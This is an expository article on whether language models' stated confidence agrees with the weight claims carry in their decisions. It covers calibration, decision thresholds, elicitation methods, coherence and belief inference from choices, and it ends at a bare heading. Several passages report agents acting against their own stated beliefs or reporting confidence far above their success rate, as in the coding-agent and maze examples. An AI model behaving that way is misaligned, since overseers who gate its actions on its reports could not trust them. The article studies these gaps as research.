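# Whether a Language Model's Stated Confidence Matches the Weight a Claim Carries in Its Behaviour

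## Stated confidence, influence on action, and how the two can differ

A large language model asked how likely a claim is to be true will produce a number. One can also observe what the model does when the outcome depends on whether the claim is true, such as whether it answers or declines, takes a bet, or searches for more evidence. The stated number and the behaviour are separate observations of the same model, and they may not agree.

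Suppose a user asks a model in what year two countries signed a treaty, and the model puts the chance that its answer is correct at 80%. It can give the answer or say that it does not know. Which it should do also depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do compared with the benefit of a correct one. At 80% confidence, answering is worthwhile if the harm equals the benefit, but not if the harm is nine times as large. So a refusal alone does not show that the model acted inconsistently with its 80% estimate, nor does an answer alone show that the estimate influenced its decision.

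### Confidence and truth

Credence is a degree of belief on a scale from 0 to 1. Philosophers and statisticians have long tied it to the odds at which a person would bet. Researchers dispute whether language models have credences at all. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, treat this as an empirical question of whether attributing a degree of belief to a model helps predict what it will do next. Stated confidence, a more modest notion, is the probability a model gives when asked how likely a claim, or its own answer, is to be true. Researchers take it either from the words the model writes or from the probabilities it assigns to its possible outputs.

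A model is calibrated when its stated probabilities match how often its claims prove true. If it gives 60% to each of a thousand answers, about 600 of them should be correct. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses the statistician Dawid's example of a weather forecaster. A weak requirement is that the forecaster's average probability of rain should match the overall share of rainy days. Dawid's stricter requirement is that, for every probability t, it should rain on about a fraction t of the days for which the forecast was t. Calibration is therefore a property of a long record of forecasts, and the term doesn't apply to a single 80%.

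The usual summary of that record is the expected calibration error (ECE). The researcher sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence, finds the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of correct answers, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its bin. If a model gives 90% confidence for fifty answers and gets forty right, and gives 60% confidence for another fifty and gets thirty right, the gaps are 0.10 and 0, and the ECE is 0.05.

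Discrimination is how well confidence separates true claims from false ones. The standard measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, explain as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. A perfect score has an AUROC of 1, and one that does no better than chance has an AUROC of 0.5. Only the order matters, so any rescaling that preserves the order does not change the AUROC. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, illustrate the danger of ignoring the scale with a model of cancer risk. Dividing all its predictions by ten leaves its discrimination unchanged, but a man whose risk is 40%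 would be told that it is 4% and go without a biopsy.

It is just as easy to have good calibration with almost no discrimination. A model that is right 80% of the time and reports 80% for every answer has an ECE of zero, and its reports give no help in deciding which answers to trust. Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, found something close to this in a small open model of two billion parameters. When they prompted the model to score its own answers, the scores had an ECE of 0.07, yet they separated correct from incorrect answers little better than chance, and they took only eight distinct values across 10,705 answers. A linear classifier that the researchers trained on the model's internal activations had a much worse ECE, 0.22, and an AUROC of about 0.88. For choosing which answers to release, the worse-calibrated score was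 by far the better one. An order-preserving correction can repair poor calibration afterwards, whereas no such correction can help a score that fails to rank. (This is one small model, and nearly all the questions came from a single reading-comprehension dataset, so the size of the gap may not carry over to other systems.)

Both measures compare stated confidence with the truth, not with the model's behaviour. A model could score perfectly on both and still ignore its stated confidence when it acts. To detect this, a researcher has to measure behavioural weight, which is how much a claim affects what the model does, and that measurement has to account for the payoffs.

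### The decision threshold

Return to the answer at 80%. Let a correct answer earn 1 point, let a wrong one lose L points, and let abstention (declining to answer when answering is possible) score 0. If the probability that the answer is correct is p, then answering has an expected value of

p × 1 − (1 − p) × L.

This is zero or more when p is at least L/(1 + L). That value is the decision threshold, the probability above which the action is worth taking, and Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, derive it in this form for their experiments on abstention. With L = 1 the threshold is 50%, and answering at 80% is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = +0.6 points. With L = 9 the threshold is 90%, and answering is worth 0.8 − 1.8 = −1.0. The model should answer in the first case and abstain in the second, on exactly the same credence. (At L = 4 the threshold is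 itself 80%, and either choice is fine.)

Researchers write the same rule in several ways. Kalai and colleagues propose telling a model to answer only if it is more than t confident, with a penalty of t/(1 − t) points for mistakes, which is 1 point at t = 0.5 and 9 points at t = 0.9. (They also list a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, where their formula gives 3.) Terven and colleagues award 1 − τ for a correct answer and deduct τ for a mistake, so the expected score is p − τ, where p is the probability that the answer is correct. They caution that the rule gives a model a reason to abstain when its chances are poor but does not give it an accurate p, and this applies to every version. Smolin and Wilder word one problem in three ways, as a threshold of 33%, an instruction that missing a case is twice as bad as a false alarm, and a bet at 2:1. The three are equivalent for an agent that maximises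 expected value, so if a model responds differently to them, the difference is due to the wording.

Under this reasoning, a serious action doesn't require a high probability. Medicine has the clearest cases, because doctors must often act on a diagnosis that is probably wrong. *The threshold model revisited* restates Pauker and Kassirer's model for such decisions, which compares the expected utility of treating and not treating. If p is the probability that the patient has the disease, B is the benefit of treating a patient who has it, and H is the harm of treating one who does not, then treating is the better choice when p × B is at least (1 − p) × H, which is when p is at least H/(B + H). The rule for answering questions is the special case in which B is 1 and H is L.

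If missing a disease is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for testing is 1/20, so a 5% probability of disease justifies a test. A doctor who orders the test at that probability thinks the disease very unlikely, but she is right to act on the possibility. Vickers and colleagues instead start from the threshold and infer how the doctor weighs the two errors. If she would biopsy at a 10% risk of aggressive cancer, and not below, she is treating a missed cancer as nine times worse than an unnecessary biopsy. Thresholds vary widely in practice. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* describes how clinicians may treat malaria when it is not very probable, since it kills quickly, but want near certainty before they start chemotherapy for a suspicious lung lesion.

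So a claim held at 5% confidence can justify an action while one held at 80% does not, and comparing a claim's weight with the model's confidence requires knowing the payoffs. An experiment can state the payoffs in the prompt, but the model may not act on those alone. Kalai and colleagues surveyed popular benchmarks and found that the great majority give a point for a correct answer and nothing for either a mistake or an "I don't know". Under that scoring, the confidence threshold for answering is zero, because a wild guess never scores worse than abstaining. A model that training has adapted to such tests may still answer at 10% confidence when the prompt states a penalty of 9 points for a mistake. It would then seem to be failing to use its confidence, but it might be acting on payoffs other than the stated ones.

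### Two senses of weight

Even once the payoffs are settled, behavioural weight can mean two things. The first is implied credence, the probability that would make a model's choices reasonable given the payoffs it faces. If a model answers the treaty question when the penalty is 3 (a threshold of 75%) and abstains when it is 9 (a threshold of 90%), its implied credence lies between 75% and 90%, which is consistent with a stated confidence of 80%. If it still answers when the penalty is 99, its implied credence is at least 99%, and a stated confidence of 80% describes its behaviour poorly.

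The second sense is sensitivity: how much the chance of an action changes when the model's confidence changes. Smolin and Wilder model a yes-or-no choice with the equation

log-odds of acting = a + b × log-odds of the belief,

where the log-odds of a probability p are the logarithm of p/(1 − p). They infer the belief from a model's responses to many prompts, but the same curve can take stated confidence as its input. The ratio −a/b gives the log-odds of the threshold, the point at which the model acts half the time. The slope b is the sensitivity. Imagine two models whose curves both cross the halfway mark at 70%. In the first, with a slope of 5, a rise in confidence from 60% to 80% takes the chance of answering from 10% to 94%. In the second, with a slope of 0.2, the same rise takes it from 48% to 53%. A table of thresholds would show the two as identical, though confidence makes next to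 no difference to what the second one does.

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, fit a similar curve to decisions to abstain, and report an implicit threshold and a measure of how sharply behaviour changes around it. They need both numbers because a model can do well on one and badly on the other. For example, a model that always abstains below 40% confidence and always answers above it has the sharpest possible change in behaviour, but its threshold is far too low under a penalty of 9.

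### Four combinations

A model's reports may or may not match the truth, and its actions may or may not match its reports, which gives four combinations. Suppose a wrong answer loses 9 points, so the threshold for answering is 90%, and a model states 95% confidence on half of its questions and 60% on the rest. A model that follows its reports will answer the 95% questions and abstain on the others. In the calibrated rows below, the true success rates are 95% and 60%, and in the miscalibrated rows they are 70% and 35%.

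| Reports | Actions | What the model does | Expected points per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | Follow the reports | Answers at 95%, abstains at 60% | +25 |
| Calibrated | Do not follow them | Answers everything | −125 |
| Miscalibrated | Follow the reports | Answers at 95%, abstains at 60% | −100 |
| Miscalibrated | Do not follow them | Abstains on everything | 0 |

The bottom row shows that agreement between stated confidence and action is not always good. This model scores higher by acting against its stated confidence than it would by following it, though this depended on luck, since it would have lost 375 points if it had answered every question. The scores that Wang and colleagues use also reward agreement. Policy consistency is the share of a model's decisions that are best given its stated confidence, and regret is the expected value lost when a decision is not the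 best one. For example, a model that answers at 80% confidence when the penalty for a wrong answer is 9 has a regret of 1 point. Both scores assume that the stated confidence is accurate, so a badly miscalibrated model can still get a perfect score.

Published results fit the four cells only roughly. The closest match to the first cell is a study by Kumaran and colleagues, who recorded the confidence of four models on multiple-choice questions and then asked the same questions again with an option to abstain. Low confidence in the first round predicted abstention in the second. The researchers had rescaled one of their two confidence measures to match accuracy, so the calibration is partly a result of that rescaling.

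A model can report a fact accurately and still act against it. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a model steer through a small maze drawn in text. They pick out three failures in which the model correctly reported that a wall blocked the direction it had chosen, and still chose to move that way. These examples don't show how often this happens.

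Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) refer to the third combination in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* when they note that a decision maker can hold miscalibrated beliefs in good faith. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) found that coding agents put the probability of success at 77% on average, on a set of tasks of which they completed only 22%. The experiment measured only predictions, but an agent that submitted every patch it rated at 70% or higher would be acting consistently with its reports and would still submit a lot of broken code, since 62% of the predictions on failed tasks were at least that high.

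Aggarwal (2026), in *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, describes a case of the fourth kind. He asked twelve models about price movements that nobody can foresee, and let them make a call, search for more information or decline. As he added more professional-looking market data to the prompt, the share that made a call rose from 6.5% to 54.0%. The stated probabilities barely changed, and they were less accurate than a simple forecast from base rates. The result bears on sensitivity, since something other than stated confidence changed the action, but it cannot yield an implied credence because the prompt set no payoffs. The models that Wang and colleagues tested arguably belong here too. Their ECE ran from 0.47 to 0.85 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, so much of the confidence they failed to act on was wrong, although Wang and colleagues present it as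 useful and calibrated.

### Who needs which property

An operator who gates an agent's actions lets an action through when the reported confidence clears a threshold and sends the rest to a human reviewer. The operator's rule determines the decision. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) notes that confidence estimates typically need some such external rule before they can be used to make decisions. The operator therefore needs reports that track the truth, and whether the agent would have heeded them doesn't matter at the gate. The gate's usefulness depends largely on discrimination, meaning how well the reports separate correct answers from incorrect ones. In the test by Alves and Vermeersch, a gate set at 0.5 on the model's prompted self-scores passed almost every answer, and 82% of what it passed was correct, against 80% with no gate. The trained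 classifier, at the same setting, passed 76% of the correct answers, and 95% of what it passed was correct. Kaddour and colleagues warn that automatic acceptance based on poorly calibrated reports is dangerous, and their own agents would have passed most gates.

Tools make the operator's job harder. An agent's confidence that a tool call is warranted and its confidence in the final answer can err in different directions, according to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026). When they do, no single correction will fix both. A gate also covers only the steps at which the operator asks for a confidence figure. Between those steps, the agent decides which file to open and whether to look anything up, and the operator does depend on it to act in line with its confidence.

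Using an agent's stated confidence to explain its decisions assumes that the confidence it states influenced those decisions. Yamin and colleagues give the example of a medical agent that fails to ask a patient follow-up questions. It may be overconfident about the diagnosis, or it may be treating questions as a burden on the patient. The first is a problem with its beliefs and the second with its preferences, so they need different fixes. Okcu and colleagues add a third possibility, in which the agent's information and preferences are both sound but do not determine its action. If the agent states 95% confidence in its diagnosis, a developer will probably suspect overconfidence and try to correct it. This may make the stated confidence more accurate, but the agent will still not ask follow-up questions if that confidence played no part in its decision.

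## How a confidence figure is obtained from a model

The 80% in the treaty example could have come from the model's own words, from the probabilities it assigned to possible words, or from how often it gave the same answer when asked repeatedly. These methods often produce different figures for the same answer, so an apparent mismatch between confidence and behaviour may depend on which figure the researcher used.

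### Asking for a number or phrase

The simplest method is to ask the model how confident it is. Its reply, a number or phrase, is a form of stated confidence called verbal confidence. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked models to answer a question and score their answer from 0 (no belief in it) to 10 (full confidence), then divided the score by ten. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) asked for separate probabilities of "yes" and "no" and rescaled them to sum to one. Zhang and colleagues describe earlier work by Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), who examined whether models can express calibrated uncertainty in words, and by Tian and colleagues (2023), who compared verbal scores with token probabilities.

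Asking for a probability works with any model that can answer a question, including closed models that return only text, but the figures tend to be coarse. When Li and colleagues asked Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model, for 960 probabilities, it gave only eight distinct values, and 70% of its answers were either 0.05 or 0.95.

### Reading token probabilities

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Log-probability confidence is any confidence figure computed from these probabilities. For a multiple-choice question, the researcher takes the probabilities of the option letters and rescales them to sum to one.

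Free-form answers are harder, because a model can word the same answer in many ways and each wording takes a share of the probability. One solution is to turn the matter into a yes-or-no question. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, follow a template that Kadavath and colleagues published in 2022. The prompt contains the question and the answer, followed by "Is the answer correct? (a) Yes (b) No". The confidence is then

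P(a) / (P(a) + P(b)),

where P(a) and P(b) are the probabilities that the model's next token is (a) or (b). The rescaling hides how much probability went elsewhere. Li and colleagues kept track of this, and found that "yes" and "no" together usually had about 97% of the probability. But when the question asked whether one of two labels applied, they had less than 80% in nearly a third of cases.

Token probabilities are often too extreme, and temperature scaling is a standard correction. The researcher divides every logit by a constant T before applying the softmax, and chooses T so that the resulting probabilities fit a set of questions with known answers. When there are two options, this divides the log-odds by T, so a T of 2 turns 95% into 81%. The scores then keep their order, so discrimination does not change. A value of T that suits trivia questions may be wrong for medical ones.

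### Sampling the same question repeatedly

The third method is to ask the model the same question several times, with some randomness in how it picks its tokens, and count how often the answers agree. Since "1921" and "It was signed in 1921" are the same answer, the researcher first groups the samples by meaning, often with the help of a second model. The share of samples that match the original answer can serve as the model's confidence in that answer.

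Many researchers instead compute semantic entropy, which measures how scattered the samples are. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) gives the formula as

H = −Σ q log₂ q,

where q is the share of samples in each group and the sum runs over the groups. With five samples, H is 0 if all of them agree and 2.32 bits if all five differ. Zhang and colleagues use a variant that weights the groups by the probabilities of the sampled texts. Entropy is not a probability, so one can check whether it falls as verbal confidence rises, but it makes no sense to ask whether the two are equal.

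Sampling several answers to the same question can reveal uncertainty that the individual token probabilities don't show, because a model can give each token a high probability as it writes and still produce a different answer next time. But sampling measures consistency, not accuracy, and a model that has learned a false date may repeat it every time.

### A constructed example

Suppose a model answers the treaty question with "1921". The figures below are invented. The last column uses the decision threshold from the previous section, with 1 point for a correct answer.

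| Method | What the researcher observes | Confidence | Answering is worthwhile if a mistake costs at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking | The model writes "90%" | 90% | 9 points |
| Token probabilities | (a) Yes has 0.60 and (b) No has 0.20, so 0.60/0.80 | 75% | 3 points |
| Sampling | Of ten samples, six say 1921, three say 1922 and one says 1925 | 60% | 1.5 points |

The semantic entropy of the ten samples is 1.30 bits, where the maximum, reached if all ten differ in meaning, is 3.32 bits. Temperature scaling at T = 2 would lower the 75% figure to 63%.

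Suppose a wrong answer loses 4 points and the model abstains. Abstaining is inconsistent with its stated confidence but consistent with the other two figures. A researcher who had only asked the model for a number would conclude that its behaviour doesn't follow its confidence, while one who had only sampled answers would conclude that it does. Neither made a measurement error, because the three figures measure different things. The first is the confidence the model states when asked, the second is its rating of an answer it has been shown, and the third is how often it would give that answer.

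### Calibration in recent models

Pal and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The average ECE was 0.127 for verbal confidence, 0.117 for sampling and 0.428 for token probabilities. These averages cover different tasks and models. The verbal figures come from forecasting and trivia questions, while the researchers used sampling only with open models on four other datasets. The small difference between the two is therefore weak evidence that sampling is better calibrated than verbal confidence, although token probabilities look much worse than either.

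Zhang and colleagues report higher errors for verbal confidence on eight classification tasks. The average ECE was 0.191 for base models, which have only learned to predict text, and 0.287 for instruction-tuned models, which were trained further to follow instructions. The models came from the open LLaMA, Mistral and Qwen families. Neither study tested the strongest closed models of 2026.

The previous section gave ECEs from 0.07 to 0.85. Much of this range probably comes from differences in how hard the questions were. A model that reports 90% confidence for every answer has an ECE of 0.05 on a test where it gets 85% right, and 0.70 on one where it gets 20% right. So a low ECE on an easy benchmark is weak evidence that a model will be well calibrated on hard questions.

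### Verbal confidence compared with internal signals

In a study from August 2026, Zhang and colleagues examined whether a model's verbal confidence agrees with its own token probabilities. They tested 30 models on the eight classification tasks, and on two tasks with free-form answers they used semantic entropy instead of token probabilities.

Across individual classification questions, the average correlation between the two figures was 0.135. This is very weak, since it means one figure accounts for less than 2% of the variation in the other. When the researchers averaged both figures within each combination of task, model and prompt, the correlation rose to 0.48, partly because instruction-tuned models scored higher on both. The correlation between these averages was 0.26 for base models alone and about zero for instruction-tuned models alone.

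The correlation is weak partly because, in larger instruction-tuned models, token probabilities are often close to 1 and verbal scores also cluster at high values, which leaves little variation to correlate. Zhang and colleagues describe verbal confidence as a lossy channel, since many different internal states can produce the same score. They found that more widely spread verbal scores correlated better with token probabilities but differed more from them in value. The weak correlation therefore doesn't prove that the two figures are unrelated, and a model that used more of the scale would not necessarily be better calibrated.

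A strong correlation also would not show that either figure was right. On Ruin Names, a task about humorous misspellings of names, accuracy was fairly low but the correlation was high. The researchers suggest that both figures may depend on how familiar a name looks, even when the model picks the wrong option.

For free-form answers, verbal confidence tracked semantic entropy better on trivia questions than on questions about a conversation. Even a weak signal can be useful. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a small test on one model, GPT-4.1 nano, in which they took 16 answers to each question. A simple majority vote was right 73% of the time, and weighting each answer by the model's score from 0 to 10 raised this to 78%.

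### Effects of wording and post-training

The text around a question can change the confidence a model reports, even when that text has no bearing on the answer. Zhang and colleagues put criticism, approval or irrelevant text before their prompts, and all three raised verbal confidence while weakening its correlation with token probabilities. Instructing the model to report the probabilities in its final layer made no significant difference. When the prompt included sample scores that were all identical, the model's own scores tended to fall within a narrow range, and very high sample scores pushed them upwards.

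Asking a model for its confidence does not appear to affect its answer. When the researchers removed the request, accuracy stayed the same and token probabilities hardly changed. A difference in tone between prompts is a greater risk when comparing stated confidence with behaviour. If the prompt asking for confidence is friendlier or harsher than the one asking for a decision, the stated confidence and the decision may disagree because of tone alone.

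Post-training, the training a model receives after it has learned to predict text, also seems to matter. Besides having a higher ECE, the instruction-tuned models showed a larger gap between verbal confidence and token probabilities than the base models did, 0.271 against 0.241 on the researchers' distance measure. The correlation between the two across individual questions was slightly higher in the instruction-tuned models, 0.172 against 0.118, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Zhang and colleagues compared finished models and do not claim to know which part of the training is responsible.

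### Stated answers and text completion

For most questions, nobody knows the right level of confidence. Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Exhibit Cognitive Dissonance?*, avoided this problem by using dice, coins and random choices, where the correct probabilities are known. They might tell a model that a die is fair and ask, as a multiple-choice question, for the probability that it lands on 2. They call the reply the Stated Answer. Separately, they gave the model a short text about the same die, ending with "The die lands on face", and read the probabilities it assigned to each number as the next token. They call this distribution the Revealed Belief. If the model answered 1/6 and its next-token probabilities matched that answer, each face would get about 17%.

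The researchers tested open-weight models from around May 2024. The large ones nearly always chose the correct probability when all outcomes were equally likely, but their completions were skewed, usually towards the first option, such as face 1 or choice A. The researchers measured the skew as the largest gap between the model's probability and the true one for any single outcome. For one die, the average gap ranged from 0.06 to 0.17 across the base models. With a six-sided die, a gap of 0.11 could mean that the model gives one face 28%. When the text mentioned an earlier roll, which should make no difference, the gap ranged from 0.13 to 0.41. The models also preferred "Left" to "Right" when the text called the two equally likely, and swapping the two words did not fully remove the preference. The base models' completions were at least as accurate as those of the instruction-tuned models.

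On some questions the completions were more accurate than the stated answers. When the text included the fact that the die had landed on an even number, the completions gave odd numbers almost no probability, but the multiple-choice answers were often wrong. Knowledge that seems to be missing when a model is tested in one format may therefore be evident in the other.

It is less clear that the completions reveal a belief. People who write about dice may mention some numbers more often than real dice produce them, and a good predictor of text should then do the same. The experiment does show that a model can state a probability of 1/6 for each face without writing as though each face had that probability. But it can't yield an implied credence, because there are no payoffs and a model loses nothing by putting 28% on one face.

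In later studies, Zhang and colleagues extended the comparison from chance events to the model's confidence in its own answers, and Pal and colleagues replaced text completion with bets and other decisions.

### Do the probabilities fit together?

Probabilities are coherent when they obey the rules of probability across related questions. In an example from Li and colleagues, a model that assigns 0.7 to a claim and 0.6 to its negation is incoherent, because the two should sum to one. Checking coherence does not require knowing whether the claim is true.

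Li and colleagues ran such checks on 160 items, some about whether one sentence follows from another and some about medical research. Exactly one of three labels applied to each item. For each label, they asked whether it applied, whether it did not apply, and whether one of the other two did. They then asked which of the three was right. They compared Qwen3.8-27B with Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text. The table covers the 480 pairs of a statement and its negation.

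| Source of the probabilities | Average distance of the sum from 1 | "Yes" to both | "No" to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.064 | 31 | 1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, verbal | 0.122 | 47 | 10 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, token probabilities | 0.293 | 4 | 196 |

Jev came closest, but its errors were still about five times as large as random variation between repeated requests would produce. When the researchers asked about the three labels separately, Jev's probabilities summed to 1.14 on average. Qwen's token probabilities summed to 0.71.

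The two rows for Qwen are the most informative because they describe the same model. Its verbal confidence leans towards accepting both a statement and its negation, while its token probabilities lean towards rejecting both. Li and colleagues conclude that some of the incoherence comes from how the probabilities are read rather than from the model's underlying judgement. They did not test simple rewordings, so some of the incoherence may be sensitivity to phrasing. Results also vary by model. Li and colleagues cite a comparison with human judges in which GPT-5's probabilities for two complementary events summed to almost exactly one.

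Bayes' rule is a further test, since it fixes how a probability should change with new evidence. Suppose a model gives a claim 30%, and says that a certain piece of evidence has an 80% chance of appearing if the claim is true and a 20% chance if it is false. Once the evidence appears, the probability should be

(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.63.

*BASIL* (2025) describes a test that compares a model's probability after it sees new evidence with the one that Bayes' rule derives from its earlier estimates. If the model's probability has moved further than the rule implies, the model has overreacted by its own standards. A Bayesian's current probability must also equal the average of the probabilities it expects to hold after the next observation. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) describes earlier experiments with simple synthetic data in which language models broke this condition.

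Freedman and Toni (2025), in *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, concluded that the models of the time could not represent probabilities rationally and coherently. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports more mixed results. Probabilities collected in separate conversations often broke the rules of probability, but those that stronger models gave within a single dialogue were mostly coherent, perhaps because a model that can see its earlier answers makes the next one consistent with them. The models were still poor at Bayesian updating when they answered without reasoning first, even in a simple case where a formula gives the correct result. Because coherence within one dialogue may not extend across several, a researcher who asks for a model's confidence in one conversation and observes its action in another cannot assume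 that the first figure still holds.

### Coherence and action

A model's confidence reports can be coherent with one another even if the model doesn't act on them. For example, a model might coherently give a claim 70% and its negation 30%, then contradict those reports by betting at even odds that the claim is false.

A model's stated probabilities can also be incoherent and still match how it acts. As Yamin and colleagues point out, a decision maker can truthfully hold beliefs that do not form a proper probability distribution. Suppose a model gives 0.7 to a claim and 0.6 to its negation, and prices bets by those probabilities. It pays 70 cents for a ticket that returns a dollar if the claim is true, and 60 cents for one that returns a dollar if the claim is false. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the model spends $1.30 and gets back $1.00. Philosophers use sure losses like this to argue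 that beliefs should be coherent. But this model loses the 30 cents only because it acts on both of its reports, and a model that ignored its reports when betting might lose nothing.

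## Inferring a model's credence from its choices

A researcher can try to infer a model's probability for a claim from what the model does, instead of asking for it. Philosophers and economists were trying this with people long before language models existed. They found it difficult because a choice depends on the chooser's preferences as well as its beliefs, and the same difficulty applies to models.

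### Reading belief from bets

In his 1926 essay "Truth and Probability", the philosopher Frank Ramsey set out the idea of inferring a person's confidence from their choices. One of his examples is a walker at a crossroads who thinks he knows the way but could cross a field to ask someone. The farther he would go to ask, the less sure he must be. Suppose arriving by the right road is worth 10 points more to him than arriving by the wrong one. If his confidence in his road is p, asking gains him (1 − p) × 10 points on average, since it helps only when he would have gone wrong. If the longest detour he would accept loses him 2 points, then (1 − p) × 10 = 2, so p is 80%.

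Ramsey thought bets for money measured belief only roughly, because an extra pound means less to a rich man than to a poor one, and some people enjoy gambling while others avoid it. He therefore proposed measuring a person's values through her choices as well. The method begins with an event she does not care about in itself, such as a coin toss. If she prefers outcome A to outcome B, but does not mind whether she gets A on heads and B on tails or the reverse, she must consider heads and tails equally likely. Her choices involving the coin then place outcomes on a scale of value. An outcome lies halfway between A and B if she is indifferent between having it for certain and tossing the coin for A or B. Once enough outcomes are on this scale, the odds she accepts on any other claim give her credence in it.

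The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti, who reached similar ideas independently, inferred credences from prices. A person names a price for a ticket that pays $1 if a claim is true, and an opponent then chooses to buy the ticket from her or sell it to her at that price. If her credence is 80%, she has good reason to say 80 cents. At 90 cents the opponent could sell her the ticket for more than she thinks it is worth, and at 70 cents he could buy it for less. De Finetti showed that her prices expose her to a sure loss unless they obey the rules of probability, which the prices of 70 and 60 cents in the previous section did not.

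Leonard Savage, in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), started from preferences alone and listed conditions that a rational person's preferences among actions should satisfy. One is that if she would prefer one action to another whether she learned that a claim was true or that it was false, she should also prefer it without knowing. Savage proved that anyone who meets all his conditions chooses as though she had a single set of probabilities and a scale of values, and were maximising expected value. An observer could then recover her beliefs from enough of her choices.

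### Different beliefs behind the same choice

Savage's result assumes that an outcome is worth the same to a person whichever way the uncertain matter turns out, and this assumption often fails in practice. For example, someone who pays $500 a year for home insurance that would pay out $250,000 after a fire seems to put the chance of a fire at 0.2%. But she may think the chance is 0.1% and be willing to pay twice the expected payout because the money would matter much more to her if her house had burned down.

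In the treatment rule from the first section, a doctor compares the expected benefit of treating, p × B, with the expected harm, (1 − p) × H. Only these two products affect the decision. Both equal 2.1 for a doctor who thinks illness is 30% likely, with B = 7 and H = 3, for one who thinks it 50% likely, with B and H both 4.2, and for one who thinks it 70% likely, with B = 3 and H = 7. All three are indifferent about treating this patient, so an observer could not tell them apart by that decision. Economists call this an identification problem, which Charles Manski illustrated in 2002 with the ultimatum game. In that game, one player proposes how to split a sum, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. A proposer who offers half may be generous, or may be selfish and expect the other player to refuse anything less.

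Risk aversion can also look like low confidence. Suppose a person is 80% sure of a claim and holds a ticket that pays $100 if it is true. If she values an amount of money at its square root, the ticket is worth 0.8 × √100 = 8 units to her, the same as $64 in cash. She would trade the ticket for anything above $64, and an observer who assumed she valued every dollar equally would infer a credence of 64%.

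An unstated penalty has the same effect, since a model may act on payoffs other than those in the prompt. If the prompt sets a penalty of 2 points for a mistake but the model acts as though it were 5, the model will abstain at 80% confidence. A researcher who assumes the model is acting on the stated penalty will then wrongly infer that its credence is below 67%.

With people, experimenters reduce the problem by paying them, since they can fairly safely assume that people prefer more money to less. They can't make an equally safe assumption about a language model. Points offered in a prompt may affect its behaviour a great deal or hardly at all. A researcher therefore has to defend a claim about the model's utility, meaning the value it places on each outcome, or find a test that works whatever the utility is.

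### Whether people act on the beliefs they state

People's actions don't always match their beliefs either, even when they have money at stake. In *An Experimental Study of Belief Learning Using Elicited Beliefs* (Nyarko and Schotter, 2002), 28 students played a simple game for 60 rounds, each against the same opponent throughout. In every round, both players chose Green or Red, and one player's gain was the other's loss. Before choosing, each player wrote down the probability that the opponent would play each colour.

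The researchers used a scoring rule to pay players for accurate predictions. A player who gave probability r to the colour the opponent chose received 10 × (1 − (1 − r)²) cents. Under this rule, players earn the most on average by reporting what they believe. If a player believes that Red is 80% likely, reporting 80% earns her 8.4 cents on average, reporting 100% earns 8.0 and reporting 50% earns 7.5. Predictions could earn at most $6 over the session, while the game paid about $15, so players had little reason to change how they played in order to earn more from their predictions.

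Players chose the best response to their stated belief in 1,272 of 1,680 choices (76%), compared with the 50% expected from random choices. Only about 55% of choices were best responses to beliefs that the researchers calculated from the opponent's past play, whether they used the last move or the average of all earlier moves. Players mostly acted on their stated beliefs even though those beliefs predicted the opponent's moves slightly less well than the average did. Under the scoring rule, the stated beliefs earned $4.26 per player, while the average would have earned $4.43.

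This test is fairly coarse. The first player should choose Green whenever she thinks the opponent is more than 40% likely to do so, so beliefs of 45% and 95% call for the same move. It is also uncertain whether the belief leads to the move. Nyarko and Schotter credit a referee with suggesting that players might choose a move first and then state a belief that justifies it.

Other experiments found less agreement. In *Stated Beliefs and Play in Normal-Form Games*, Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker (2008) used 14 games with three options for each player. The players failed to choose the best response to their own stated beliefs almost half the time. Their stated beliefs reflected deeper strategic thinking than their moves did, so the researchers suggest that people see a game differently when choosing a move than when predicting one. Rey-Biel used ten games of the same size in *Equilibrium play and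 best response to (stated) beliefs in normal form games* and found that 67% of moves were best responses to the players' stated beliefs.

These percentages are not directly comparable, because random choices would match stated beliefs half the time with two options and a third of the time with three. If people follow their stated belief in some share of their choices and pick at random in the rest, Nyarko and Schotter's 76% and Rey-Biel's 67% both imply that this share is about half. The figure for Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker implies little more than a quarter. It would therefore be strange to require perfect agreement from a language model, at least when deciding whether it has beliefs in the sense that people do.

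Asking people for their beliefs can also change what they do next. Rutström and Wilcox (2008), in *Stated Beliefs Versus Inferred Beliefs*, found this effect in a repeated game, but only among players whose possible payoffs were very unequal. Nyarko and Schotter compared sessions with and without belief questions and found no sign that the questions made players focus on their stated beliefs.

### A test that assumes no particular utility

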